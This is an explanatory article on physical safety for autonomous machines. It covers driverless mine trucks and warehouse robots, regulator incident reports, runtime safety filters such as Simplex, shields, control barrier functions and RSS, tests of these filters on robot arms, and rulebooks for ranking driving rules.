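The size of the bubble is calculated in much the same way as the separation distance for robot arms. Suppose the truck travels at 40 kilometres an hour (11.1 metres a second), takes one second to react and then slows by 2 metres a second every second. It travels 11 metres before braking and 31 metres while braking, for a total of 42 metres. If the supervisor is approaching at the same speed and stops in the same distance, the two need 84 metres between them.

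If the radio network fails, the loss of signal itself makes the truck stop, much as a cut wire stops a robot cell. ISO requires every driverless machine to have an onboard means of stopping itself. Trucks also stop if a staffed vehicle nearby drops off the network, since the system can no longer locate it.

People can stop the trucks as well. The control room has an "all-stop" that halts every machine under its command, and workers on the ground carry a portable stop device where the risk assessment requires one. After either kind of stop, a truck may move again only when an operator intervenes. A worker can board a truck safely only when it is in "approach mode", in which it will not move unless somebody on board acts.

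Stopping is a good response to nearly all of these events. A stationary haul truck on a closed road blocks production, but there is no public traffic to hit it from behind at 100 kilometres an hour. The department's code reflects this by making it a reportable incident when a truck fails to stop on command, but not when one fails to start.

### A warehouse robot meets a worker

Warehouse robots work much closer to people and rely less on a control room and more on their own sensors. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, from automated forklifts to small carts. ISO (2023) distinguishes confined zones, with an enclosure meant to keep everyone out, from restricted zones, which only authorised people may enter. It also has an annex on preparing the floor, because the condition of the operating zone has a large effect on safety.

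When a worker steps out from behind a rack into a robot's path, a laser scanner at the front of the robot, which ISO calls a virtual bumper, detects the obstruction. The robot slows when something enters the scanner's warning field and stops when it enters the protective field, as a robot arm does. A pressure-sensitive bumper is the backup if the robot touches anything. Once the worker has walked on, the robot may restart without anyone's permission. The robot doesn't need to recognise the object as a person at any point in this sequence.

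According to *ISO 3691-4:2023*, a guide from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the brakes must be able to stop the robot within the range at which it can detect people. They must also engage automatically if the power fails or the robot loses control of its speed or steering. The load has to stay in place during an emergency stop so that it isn't thrown at a worker.

A robot that travels at 1.5 metres per second, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared needs 1.05 metres to stop. At half the speed it needs 0.34 metres, so slowing down early greatly reduces the stopping distance. A clearance of 1.05 metres is enough if the person ahead is standing still, but a worker walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second would cover another 1.9 metres before the robot stopped. Where designers expect people to walk towards robots, the robots must monitor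 a much longer stretch of floor or travel more slowly.

Complying with ISO 3691-4 does not by itself show that a particular warehouse is safe. Dossogne (2023), in *How to guarantee safe operation of AGV and AMRs systems?*, points out that companies install these robots in existing systems, so compliance with the standard alone may not satisfy European machinery law. ISO 3691-4 refers to some forty other standards.

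### When an assumption fails

The best evidence on closed sites comes from accidents that regulators investigated, because they show which assumption gave way.

In 2014, a control room operator at an open-pit mine directed a driverless truck to turn right at an intersection and loop round to an excavator. The intersection existed in the control system, but nobody had marked it on the ground. The driver of an oncoming water cart did not know the truck was about to turn, tried to swerve when it did, and suffered minor injuries in the collision. Canadian Mining Journal's *SAFETY* identifies the mine as BHP's Jimblebar.

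WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* attributes the collision between a driverless truck and a water cart to inadequate procedures for planning and assigning roads in the control system. The truck detected the cart, but at about 40 kilometres an hour it was too late to avoid it. The cart's driver had a display for following the truck's path but was not fully aware of where the truck would go. The sensors worked and the truck's map was correct. The mistake was to assume that people on the road had the same map. The code of practice, which the state approved the next year, lists virtual intersections that are not marked on the ground among the risks to consider.

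Rain caused another collision at Jimblebar on 16 March 2019. Mining Technology's *Two autonomous trucks collide in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar hub* reports that two driverless trucks met on a slippery haul road, one loaded and moving at 27 kilometres an hour, the other empty and moving at 14. One slid into the other, but nobody was nearby or hurt.

In this case the separation rules were adequate, but they depended on the road having enough grip. At 27 kilometres an hour, a vehicle on a level road with a friction coefficient of 0.4 can stop in about 7 metres. If mud cuts the coefficient to 0.1, it needs 29 metres, and an operator in Perth cannot feel the loss of grip. Mining Technology notes that the code contains only a general statement on suspending operations in adverse weather. According to the trade outlet Fully Loaded, the regulator issued an improvement notice and stressed that somebody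 must verify local conditions.

WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes a near miss that followed a lost signal. When a trailer that provided wireless coverage broke down, the control system correctly stopped two driverless trucks. Staff concluded that the trucks had lost their connection and could not restart, so they sent two operators to board them and drive them away manually. Meanwhile, other staff had the vehicles in the area switched off.

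But the trucks had never lost their connection. They had stopped because staffed vehicles nearby had lost theirs, and the safety bubbles around those vehicles were holding the trucks in place. When the last vehicle was turned off, its bubble disappeared. The trucks resumed their last command, sounded their horns twice and drove forward. One operator climbed into the cab and took control. The other got out of the way as the second truck drove past.

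Every rule in the system worked as its engineers had written it. The operators assumed that a stationary truck was disabled and did not check the mode lights, which are the only visible difference. WorkSafe adds that earlier communication faults may have made staff less wary, that people could override functions meant as critical safety controls, and that the trucks did not detect a person about to board. A warehouse robot can also restart on its own, but its scanner still covers a worker standing in front of it, whereas the truck relied on a radio in someone else's vehicle.

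WorkSafe Western Australia's 2021 recommendations are mostly about people and networks. The regulator advised mines to define the states in which someone may approach a truck, make those states recognisable in the field, build robust networks, and assess the risk before letting anyone override a safety control.

Entry rules depend just as much on people following them. At another Western Australian mine, supervisors in a light vehicle entered a controlled single-lane area without following the entry process, because an empty haul truck had just left and they assumed the road was clear. A loaded truck hit them on the way out. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 214* does not describe the truck as driverless, but the problem is much the same either way, because a control system can only grant or refuse permission to people who request it.

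People working near partly automated machines also need to be told where the machines are. At the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales, a semi-autonomous dozer pushed into an excavator and trapped the excavator's driver, whom rescuers freed unhurt. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* found that piled-up material had blocked the excavator drivers' view of the dozers. The excavator driver and the dozers' operator had also talked without establishing where all of the dozers were working.

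### Fleets and safety records

Autonomous driving on closed sites is now a large business. The Chinese supplier CiDi had more than 1,700 vehicles at about 30 quarries and coal mines, mostly in China (Nordqvist, 2026, *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines before they do on public roads*). By August 2026, its total shipments were reported to exceed 1,900 (Gonzalez, 2026, *CiDi reports 1,900 autonomous mining trucks shipped as deployment scales*). At Australia's Roy Hill mine, a converted fleet of 78 driverless trucks has moved more than 500 million tonnes of material (The Construction Index, 2026, *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes*).

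These figures show that the method works commercially, but trucks shipped and tonnes moved do not measure safety. A safety comparison would require collisions and injuries per kilometre or per hour for driverless and staffed trucks on similar roads. The regulators' general statistics do not provide this comparison. WorkSafe Mines Safety's *Incident Summary November 2025 edition* (2025) calls traffic management a critical risk in Western Australian mines and says that operators report vehicle incidents too frequently, but it sorts the incidents by vehicle type, not by whether the vehicle had a driver.

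Distance figures would help if companies defined them. In early 2019, the iron ore producer Fortescue said its driverless trucks had "safely travelled" more than 24.7 million kilometres since 2012, CIO Australia reported in an article about a low-speed collision between two of them. If "safely" meant without a death, that record would rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate above roughly one death per 8 million kilometres. It would show that the trucks were safer than staffed ones only if staffed trucks had a higher death rate than that on the same kind of road.

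The argument for closed sites therefore rests mainly on how the controls work. It is fairly strong, since a driverless truck has no driver to injure, and the Jimblebar collision in the rain hurt nobody for that reason. The remaining risk falls on people who still have to enter the zone, such as water cart drivers, supervisors and the crews who recover stopped trucks.

### What the truck loses at the gate

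The department warns that automation is not "plug and play" because a mine needs surveys, a radio network, a control room, new procedures and training for everyone who enters. Operators must repeat most of this work at each new site, though adding another truck to a site that already has these things is comparatively easy.

Some sites also change faster than others. Komatsu and the software company TIER IV plan to put driverless dump trucks on quarry and construction sites in 2027, according to The Construction Index's *Komatsu to develop driverless dump truck systems* (2026). A construction site has a gate and a manager, but its roads may move from week to week. The 2014 collision shows that a single road change can lead to a crash if nobody tells the drivers.

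On a public street, the operator also has no gate to control who enters. ISO 3691-4 excludes public roads and public zones, which it defines as spaces open to people "without specific training, instruction or awareness". Pedestrians carry no position units, so the vehicle must rely on its own sensors to detect them, and each of the four detection failures becomes a direct danger. A contractor can also close a lane overnight without telling the map's owner.

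Authority over the whole site is perhaps the hardest safeguard to replace on public roads. When a rock falls on a mine's haul road, the control room can close the road, hold every truck and send a crew to clear it. In heavy rain, it can stop the whole operation. A robotaxi company can call its own cars off the street but can't order anyone else off it, and a car that stops in place may block an ambulance. The company can still choose where, when and in what weather its cars drive.

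## Software that checks a learned controller's actions

Where neither a fence nor control of the whole site can keep people away, more of the protection has to come from runtime filters, which check each action a learned policy proposes before the motors carry it out. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a design in which the policy issues commands to complete the task, and a separate filter passes them on unchanged unless they would endanger the machine or the people around it.

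Engineers can verify a filter without analysing the policy, as they can with a fenced cell, so verification gets no harder as the policy grows more complex. However, a filter needs more information than a gate switch does: where the machine and the obstacles are, how quickly the machine can stop, and which states count as dangerous.

A machine can be clear of every obstacle and still be moving too fast to stop. A filter therefore has to keep it within the smaller set of states from which it can still avoid harm. Designs differ in how this set is worked out and in how the filter responds when the machine reaches the edge of it.

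### Switching to a simple backup

The oldest of these designs, Simplex, dates from the 1990s. It has three parts: a capable but unverified controller, a simple verified backup, and a monitor that switches between them. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) argues that the design has become more important as more controllers use machine learning.

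When the monitor switches to the backup depends on what the backup can do. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a set of states recoverable if the backup, starting from any of them, can keep the machine within the set. Because the monitor checks only at intervals, it has to switch before the machine reaches the edge of this set. Designers commonly add a margin to cover the furthest the state could move between two checks.

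Suppose a cart is heading for a wall at 2 metres a second and the backup can brake at 2 metres per second squared. The cart needs 1 metre to stop. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, the policy could accelerate the cart at 2 metres per second squared until the next check. The cart would cover 0.21 metres and reach 2.2 metres a second, from which it needs 1.21 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore switch to the backup once the wall is less than 1.42 metres away. Checking every 0.01 seconds reduces this to 1.04 metres.

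Handing control back is also difficult. If the monitor returns control as soon as the cart has slowed a little, the policy may accelerate again, and control will flicker between the policy and the backup. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the backup to stay in charge for a minimum time, so that the machine has settled before the policy resumes. Hobbs and colleagues warn that this flickering, or chatter, wears out motors and makes the ride unpleasant, and they consider smoother filters the solution. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), by contrast, cites the chattering of safety filters as a reason to prefer Simplex on machines with little computing power. Both designs probably need tuning to avoid chatter.

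The design also fails if the monitor stops running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the guarantee holds only if the monitor and the backup run in every control cycle. An operating system crash that stops them leaves the machine unprotected, so running them on the same computer as the policy is risky.

Some backup controllers are too complicated to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes how to replace that verification with checks during operation. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks control groups of F-16 aircraft. The checks provably prevent collisions even though the networks occasionally issue unsafe commands.

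### Narrow rules in aircraft and cars

The best field evidence for a switching filter comes from F-16s with human pilots. In 2014, the US Air Force began equipping them with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which Hobbs and colleagues describe in detail. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it started a recovery now, and compares that path with a terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system takes over, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

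In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor called over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Its calculation did not depend on why the pilot had stopped flying, so it would have been the same if a faulty neural network had been at the controls.

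Its designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The ranking makes sense because pilots can switch the system off, and one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to do so. In 1995, researchers tested how long the system could wait before intervening by having pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results they derived the rule that a recovery does not count as a nuisance if it starts with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

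The designers also kept Auto GCAS from intervening during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. Knowing that the system was 98% reliable increased test pilots' trust. That reliability is good for a last resort behind a trained pilot, but it would be poor for a filter that had to correct an unsafe policy every few minutes.

Automatic emergency braking applies a similarly narrow rule in cars. Sensors measure the distance to the object ahead and how fast the car is closing on it, and the system brakes when the time left before impact falls below a threshold. With brakes that slow the car by 8 metres per second squared, a car approaching a stationary object at 15 metres a second needs 14 metres to stop. If the system brakes one second before impact, the car has 15 metres and just stops in time. At 30 metres a second it needs 56 metres but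 has only 30, so it hits the object at about 20 metres a second, though braking has removed about half of its kinetic energy.

The system would have to brake 1.9 seconds before impact to prevent the faster crash altogether. At that point, many drivers are about to change lanes and need no help, so braking earlier causes more false activations. Sensors can also mistake an overhead sign for an obstacle. If a driver needs the system once in 100,000 kilometres and it brakes unnecessarily once in 20,000, five out of six activations are false. On a motorway, each false activation forces the driver behind to react.

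Hobbs and colleagues observe that the acceptable balance between false alarms and missed detections depends on the consequences. A lift door that reopens for no reason delays passengers by a few seconds, so its designers can accept many false alarms in order to miss almost no one in the doorway. A car that stops for no reason in fast traffic can cause a crash.

### Shielding a policy that learns by trial and error

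During reinforcement learning, a policy may do something dangerous before it has learned not to. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a shield that protects the machine during and after training. The shield can either list the safe actions before the policy chooses one, or replace an unsafe action after the policy has chosen it. The second version also works with a policy that has finished training.

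Alshiekh and colleagues demonstrate this on a 100-litre hot-water tank. Each second, up to 1 litre flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in when the inlet valve is open. The valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear, and the tank must never overflow or run dry. The policy has to learn to save energy without breaking these rules.

A filter that reacted only at 100 litres would be too late, because a valve that had just opened could let in up to 6 litres over three seconds while nothing flowed out. The shield therefore blocks the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. It also forces the valve open when the level falls to about 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres while the valve has to stay shut.

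To compute the shield, Alshiekh and colleagues treat the problem as a game between the controller and the environment. The controller chooses the valve's position, and the environment chooses the flows within the stated limits. For the tank, the game has 602 states. An algorithm finds every state from which the controller can obey the rules whatever the environment does. The shield blocks only actions that could lead out of this set, so the controller can still experiment within it.

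When the shield replaces an unsafe action during training, the designer has to decide what reward to assign to the original action. The training program can assign it a penalty or the reward that the replacement produced. With the second option, the policy may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, because the shield always replaces them. A penalty does not guarantee that the finished policy is safe either, so Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield active after training in both cases.

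### Changing the action as little as possible

A robot arm can move in a continuous range of directions and speeds, and a complete switch to a backup would often abandon the task unnecessarily. Control barrier functions allow a filter to make small corrections instead. The designer writes a function *h*(*x*) of the machine's state *x* that is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative outside. The machine is safe as long as

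h(x) ≥ 0

The filter permits only commands that satisfy

ḣ ≥ −αh

where ḣ is the rate at which *h* changes and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. Far from the boundary, *h* is large and may fall quickly. Close to the boundary it may fall only slowly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. A machine that starts in a safe state and always obeys this condition therefore stays safe.

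Usually many commands satisfy the condition. If the policy proposes *u*(policy), the filter solves a small optimisation problem many times a second:

minimise (u − u(policy))² subject to ḣ ≥ −αh

If the proposed command already satisfies the condition, the answer is the command itself. Otherwise the filter finds the nearest command that does.

For the cart approaching a wall, let *d* be the distance to the wall, *v* the speed, *b* the strongest braking and *a* the acceleration. The cart needs *v*²/2*b* to stop, so the spare distance is h = d − v²/2b. Since *d* shrinks at rate *v* and *v* grows at rate *a*, ḣ = −v − va/b. Putting this into the condition and solving for *a* gives

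a ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

The table applies this limit to a cart moving at 2 metres a second, with *b* = 2 metres per second squared and α = 1 per second. The policy's proposed acceleration is 0.5 metres per second squared. Each row is a separate situation.

| Distance to wall | Spare distance h | Highest permitted acceleration | Command after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 3 m | +1 m/s² | +0.5 m/s² (unchanged) |
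| 3 m | 2 m | 0 | 0 |
| 2 m | 1 m | −1 m/s² | −1 m/s² |
| 1 m | 0 | −2 m/s² | −2 m/s² |

The Simplex monitor would not have intervened until the cart was 1.42 metres from the wall, and would then have braked fully. The barrier filter intervenes earlier and more gently. A larger α delays its intervention. At α = 4 per second, the cart could still accelerate at 2 metres per second squared when the wall was 2 metres away.

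### How far a car must stay behind another

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) applies similar reasoning to traffic, where the obstacle is another vehicle that may brake at any moment. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) introduced it as a set of formal rules for safe distances, dangerous situations and the proper response to them. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the minimum following distance as

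d_min = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + ρa)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

- v_r is the speed of the rear car, which has to keep the distance.
- v_f is the speed of the car in front.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- *a* is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- b_min is the least braking that the rear car will then apply.
- b_max is the hardest the front car might brake.

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. As in the Simplex example, the calculation allows for the worst the controller could do before the brakes come on.

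Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres a second (108 kilometres an hour), the response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car may accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, and the front car may brake at 8 metres per second squared. The rear car covers 15.4 metres before responding and reaches 31.5 metres a second. If it then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it needs another 124 metres to stop. The front car stops in 56.3 metres, so the minimum gap is about 83 metres. The table shows how the gap changes with the assumptions about the rear car.

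| Response time | Rear car's braking | Minimum gap | Gap in seconds of travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 83 m | 2.8 s |
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 42 m | 1.4 s |
| 0.5 s | 8 m/s² | 21 m | 0.7 s |
| 1.0 s | 6 m/s² | 66 m | 2.2 s |

The formula is the same in every row, and a computer can prove that each gap is sufficient under its assumptions, but people have to choose the assumed values. If engineers assume braking of 6 metres per second squared, the car keeps a 42-metre gap. On a wet road that allows only 4, it then hits the car in front at about 65 kilometres an hour in the worst case. Assuming 4 everywhere avoids this but requires an 83-metre gap. In dense traffic, other drivers will keep moving into that gap, and the car will have to drop back each time.

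According to *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), there would be no collisions if every road user followed the rules. RSS aims only to keep the automated car from causing an accident, and it cannot stop a speeding driver from hitting the car from behind. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which formally verifies the RSS rules, covers two cars driving towards each other in the same lane. Both cars share responsibility for stopping, so one car's safety depends on how the other brakes. Distance rules also address only part of driving, and traffic laws can conflict with one another.

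### Tests on robots that follow spoken or written instructions

Between late 2025 and late 2026, several groups attached barrier filters to trained vision-language-action models. Most of the filters left the models unchanged. These tests are informative because the filters have to work from camera images of cluttered tables, without the surveyed maps and radio beacons available in a mine.

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter called AEGIS for π0.5, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence. A vision-language model uses the scene and the instruction to identify the one obstacle the arm is most likely to hit, such as a red milk carton. A detector locates this object, and a depth camera supplies points on its surface. The software wraps one ellipsoid around the points and another around the gripper. The barrier function *h* is the distance between the two ellipsoids, and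 the filter adjusts any command that would let them touch. The calculation takes 0.356 milliseconds per step, under 2% of the cycle.

Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS in 1,600 simulated episodes with household objects near the target or in the arm's path. With AEGIS, the share of episodes without a collision rose from 17.1% to 68.9%. The robot also completed its task more often, in 67.5% of episodes instead of 57.8%, because without AEGIS the arm often knocked over an obstacle that then blocked the target.

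AEGIS protects only the gripper, so the forearm can still sweep a glass off the table. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a filter that guards the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and tracks the hazard as it moves. Across six simulated conditions, five of them with a moving hazard, the collision rate fell from 65.6% to 27.3% with the filter. The benchmark counts any disturbance of the hazard by more than 1 millimetre as a collision. When only recorded contact between robot and hazard is counted, the rate fell from 53.9% to 13.2%. In tests on a real arm, the robot touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

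*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) describes software that maps occupied space in three dimensions, without relying on a model to name the obstacle. From this map, it computes a barrier function that is zero on every surface and positive in free space. The software checks points all over the arm and on any object the arm is holding. In simulation, it raised the share of collision-free episodes from 23.1% to 91.2%, but only to 76.7% when it ignored the held object.

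Wilkinson and colleagues also ran the filter on a real robot arm that moved a banana into a bowl. The training demonstrations contained no obstacles. In one continuous trial, the arm completed the task twice while a person and a ball repeatedly entered its workspace, and *h* stayed positive throughout. This single trial shows that the filter can run fast enough on real hardware, but it doesn't provide a collision rate.

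The clearest result on a real robot comes from Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*. They placed an obstacle directly in the path of a robot arm that had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer. They used two models, π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.5, and ran each combination 20 times. The arm hit the obstacle in every run without the filter and in none with it.

However, with the filter alone, π0.5 completed only 5% of its runs and GR00T 40%. The filter had itself caused a distribution shift by pushing the arm into positions that the training demonstrations did not cover, and the model could not resume the task from there.

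Huang and colleagues solved much of this problem by changing the training data without adding more. Some of the new demonstrations reached the goal by curved or offset paths, and others went round obstacles in several ways. With the filter running, success rose to between 65% and 90%. The robot still needed the filter on the sponge task, because without it, π0.5 with the new training avoided collisions in only 65% to 80% of runs with familiar obstacles and 35% to 50% with unfamiliar ones.

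| Test | Collisions without filter | Collisions with filter | Task success without filter | Task success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, simulation | 82.9% | 31.1% | 57.8% | 67.5% |
| Agarwal, simulation | 65.6% | 27.3% | 62.9% | 61.4% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues, simulation | 76.9% | 8.8% | 49.1% | 55.5% |
| Agarwal, real arm | 11 of 16 | 3 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 11 of 16 |
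| Huang and colleagues, real arm, original training | 100% | 0% | 30–70% | 5–40% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the tasks and the definitions of a collision differ, but the filter greatly reduced collisions in every test. In the last row's study, Huang and colleagues recorded no collisions in 240 filtered runs with familiar obstacles, counting the runs with new training data. If the runs were independent, this only rules out, with 95% confidence, a collision rate above about 1.2% per run. Most such collisions would be harmless, but this bound is far looser than PL d's limit of one dangerous failure per million hours.

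### What a proof covers

Hu and colleagues prove that their filter prevents collisions between gripper and obstacle, yet 31.1% of their filtered episodes contained a collision. The proof holds only if the software has identified the right obstacle and the two ellipsoids fully enclose the real objects. More generally, a proof for a barrier filter covers only the hazards that *h* describes. It shows that *h* never falls below zero if the machine starts in a safe state, the filter has correct information about the surroundings, the machine moves as the model predicts, and at every moment some available command satisfies the condition.

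Hu and colleagues attribute their remaining collisions mainly to perception errors. The vision-language model named the wrong object, the detector put the object in the wrong place, or the software discarded too many surface points as noise and made the ellipsoid too small. The unguarded parts of the arm may account for some of the other collisions.

Agarwal measured how each source of error affected collisions in simulations where the hazard moves 300 millimetres away. The unfiltered policy collided in 46.0% of episodes. A filter that kept using the hazard's initial position lowered the rate to 30.3%, and tracking the hazard lowered it to 22.4%. The rate was still 18.4% when the filter received the hazard's exact shape and motion, so perception errors did not account for all the collisions. This filter leaves the elbow and upper arm unguarded and only approximates how the links move.

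Designers usually handle sensor error by widening the safety margin. If a sensor may be wrong by 5 centimetres, the designer can subtract 5 centimetres from *h*. Agarwal's tracker was off by about that much. But a gripper 20 centimetres wide has only 4 centimetres to spare on each side of a 28-centimetre gap, so with this margin the software would not let it through. Uncertainty estimates can help by widening the margin only where sensor readings are unreliable, provided the estimates correctly identify those places.

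A more detailed map also allows narrower margins, but it takes longer to compute. In Wilkinson and colleagues' tests, one update took 262 milliseconds with a 1-centimetre grid over the whole workspace. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 42 centimetres in that time. Using the fine grid only around the task and a 3-centimetre grid elsewhere cut the update time to 8.5 milliseconds. A map still omits any obstacle that every camera has missed, and they list unseen obstacles among the causes of their remaining collisions.

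A filter can fail if its motion model is wrong. If a wet floor halves the cart's braking, a cart that starts braking at 2 metres a second, 1 metre from the wall, hits it at 1.4 metres a second, even though the filter never calculated a negative *h*. The water tank has the same weakness. If 3 litres a second can flow in instead of 2, opening the valve at 93 litres can bring the level to 102. Alshiekh and colleagues' guarantee does not apply then, because the inflow exceeds the limit they assumed.

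Engineers can respond by planning for a range of models. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that its shield remains sound for every motion model within a stated set. Planning for the worst model in the set makes the limits stricter. If the cart's designer allows for braking half as strong, the cart's top speed at any given distance from the wall falls by 29%. Engineers can also explicitly accept a small risk. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the designer sets a threshold such as 0.01 or 0.001, and the software computes the risk of each action and uses the threshold to decide which actions to block. An inaccurate model can still make the computed risk wrong.

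People are the hardest part of a robot's surroundings to model. Strawn and Sokol (2023), in *Certifiable Safety Techniques in Mobile Robots*, note that a robot often does not know what pedestrians and other vehicles intend to do. A delivery robot can be unable to move along a busy pavement if its software assumes that a pedestrian might step in any direction at any moment. Strawn and Sokol favour probabilistic filters, which limit the chance of a collision without ruling it out. Regulators would then have to decide how large a chance is acceptable.

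Sometimes no safe action is available. If somebody pushes a box into the cart's path, 0.8 metres ahead, while the cart is moving at 2 metres a second, the spare distance becomes −0.2 metres and the condition requires braking of 2.2 metres per second squared. The brakes can deliver only 2, so the optimisation has no solution. Wilkinson and colleagues note the same limit for robot arms, since a fast enough obstacle can require the arm to move faster than its motors allow.

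The filter then needs an instruction for what to do. In Agarwal's implementation, the robot carries out the policy's original command and records the event, so it loses its protection when the danger may be greatest. Agarwal suggests adding a safe fallback. For the cart, this would be full braking, which at least reduces the speed of impact, but stopping would not be a safe fallback for the arm with the cup of water above the laptop. Designers can also reduce how often the robot needs a fallback by limiting speed wherever something could appear suddenly.

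**Unspecified hazards.** Wilkinson and colleagues' filter keeps the arm away from every occupied part of the map, except objects the task requires it to touch. It would treat a cushion and a full wine glass alike. Like the fixed limits on speed and force, it would also miss semantic hazards, such as a knife handed over blade first. Widening the margin or improving the motion model would not help, because *h* has no term for these hazards.

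Developers can use learned models to supply the missing constraints. AEGIS does this in a simple way by using a vision-language model to select which obstacle matters. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) cites work by Brunke and others that applies barrier filters to semantic constraints. Other researchers train a model to predict which situations lead to failure and use its prediction in place of a handwritten *h*. A learned prediction can cover dangers that nobody can express as a distance, but Wilkinson and colleagues object that the protection then depends on the learned model's accuracy and gives no independent guarantee in unfamiliar situations. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes the same pattern more generally, in which safeguards with broad coverage tend to be weakly enforced.

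In 6 of 624 episodes in Agarwal's tests, the vision-language model gave the hazard a plausible but incorrect name, and the filter guarded a different object. The overall collision rate was the same as with correct names, so the fault was not visible in that figure. An uncertainty estimate would help in such cases only if the model was unsure of its answer.

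## Traffic rules, operating limits and automatic stops on public roads

A barrier filter can keep a car clear of obstacles, but many duties on a public road have little to do with avoiding them. A car must wait for a school bus with flashing lights even if the lane beside it is empty, and it must obey a police officer who waves it through a red light. Engineers have to express such duties in a form that software can check. They also have to decide which duty gives way when a car cannot fulfil them all, which is rarely necessary for a robot arm behind a fence.

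### How engineers score and rank driving rules

The self-driving car company nuTonomy used a method called a rulebook. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) defines a rule as a function *r* that assigns a number to a complete outcome *x*, meaning the movements of the car and everyone around it. If *r*(*x*) = 0, the car complied with the rule, and larger numbers mean worse violations.

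The choice of scoring function matters most when the car has to break the rule. A speed limit of 45 kilometres an hour could score 1 for any speeding and 0 otherwise, but then a car that had already sped could not improve its score by slowing down. Censi and colleagues suggest counting the time spent above the limit, or multiplying that time by the excess speed. For collisions with people, they score the kinetic energy transferred to the body, so a car that can't avoid hitting someone should still brake as hard as it can.

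A rulebook is a set of these rules and a ranking of them. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule on which *x* scores worse, *x* scores better on some higher-ranked rule. For example, a car that is too close to an obstacle to stop may cross a double line to avoid it, because the rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line.

The ranking can be partial. Suppose a car comes up behind a stationary vehicle and has three options.

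| Path | Gets stuck | Crosses the lane line | Comes too close to the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop behind the vehicle | Yes | No | Yes |
| Squeeze past within the lane | No | No | Yes |
| Cross the line and pass | No | Yes | No |

A car that meets an obstacle in its lane can stop, squeeze past or cross the lane line. If the rule against getting stuck ranks highest, stopping is the worst option, and the planner may choose either of the others as long as lane-keeping and clearance are unranked relative to each other. The car squeezes past if engineers rank lane-keeping above clearance, and crosses the line if they rank clearance higher. Censi and colleagues produced both paths with the same planning software by swapping the order of these two rules.

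Some rankings involve much harder choices. In another test, Censi and colleagues gave the planner simulated input in which two oncoming vehicles suddenly appeared 12 metres ahead, one in each lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could brake at only 3.5 metres per second squared, so it needed 12.9 metres to stop and could not avoid a collision. With a single rule that minimised impact speed, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake, and hit the vehicle there. When a rule against collisions that would be the car's own fault ranked above a rule against other collisions, the planner stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle. This avoided an at-fault collision but made the impact faster. Censi and colleagues argue that regulators, not engineers, should settle such questions after public debate.

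Similar conflicts occur in real traffic. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) describes a Waymo car that swerved out of its lane when a scooter rider fell in front of it, and a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. Most people would approve of ranking the rider's safety above staying in the lane, but the Tesla's maneuver ranked comfort above staying on the correct side of the road.

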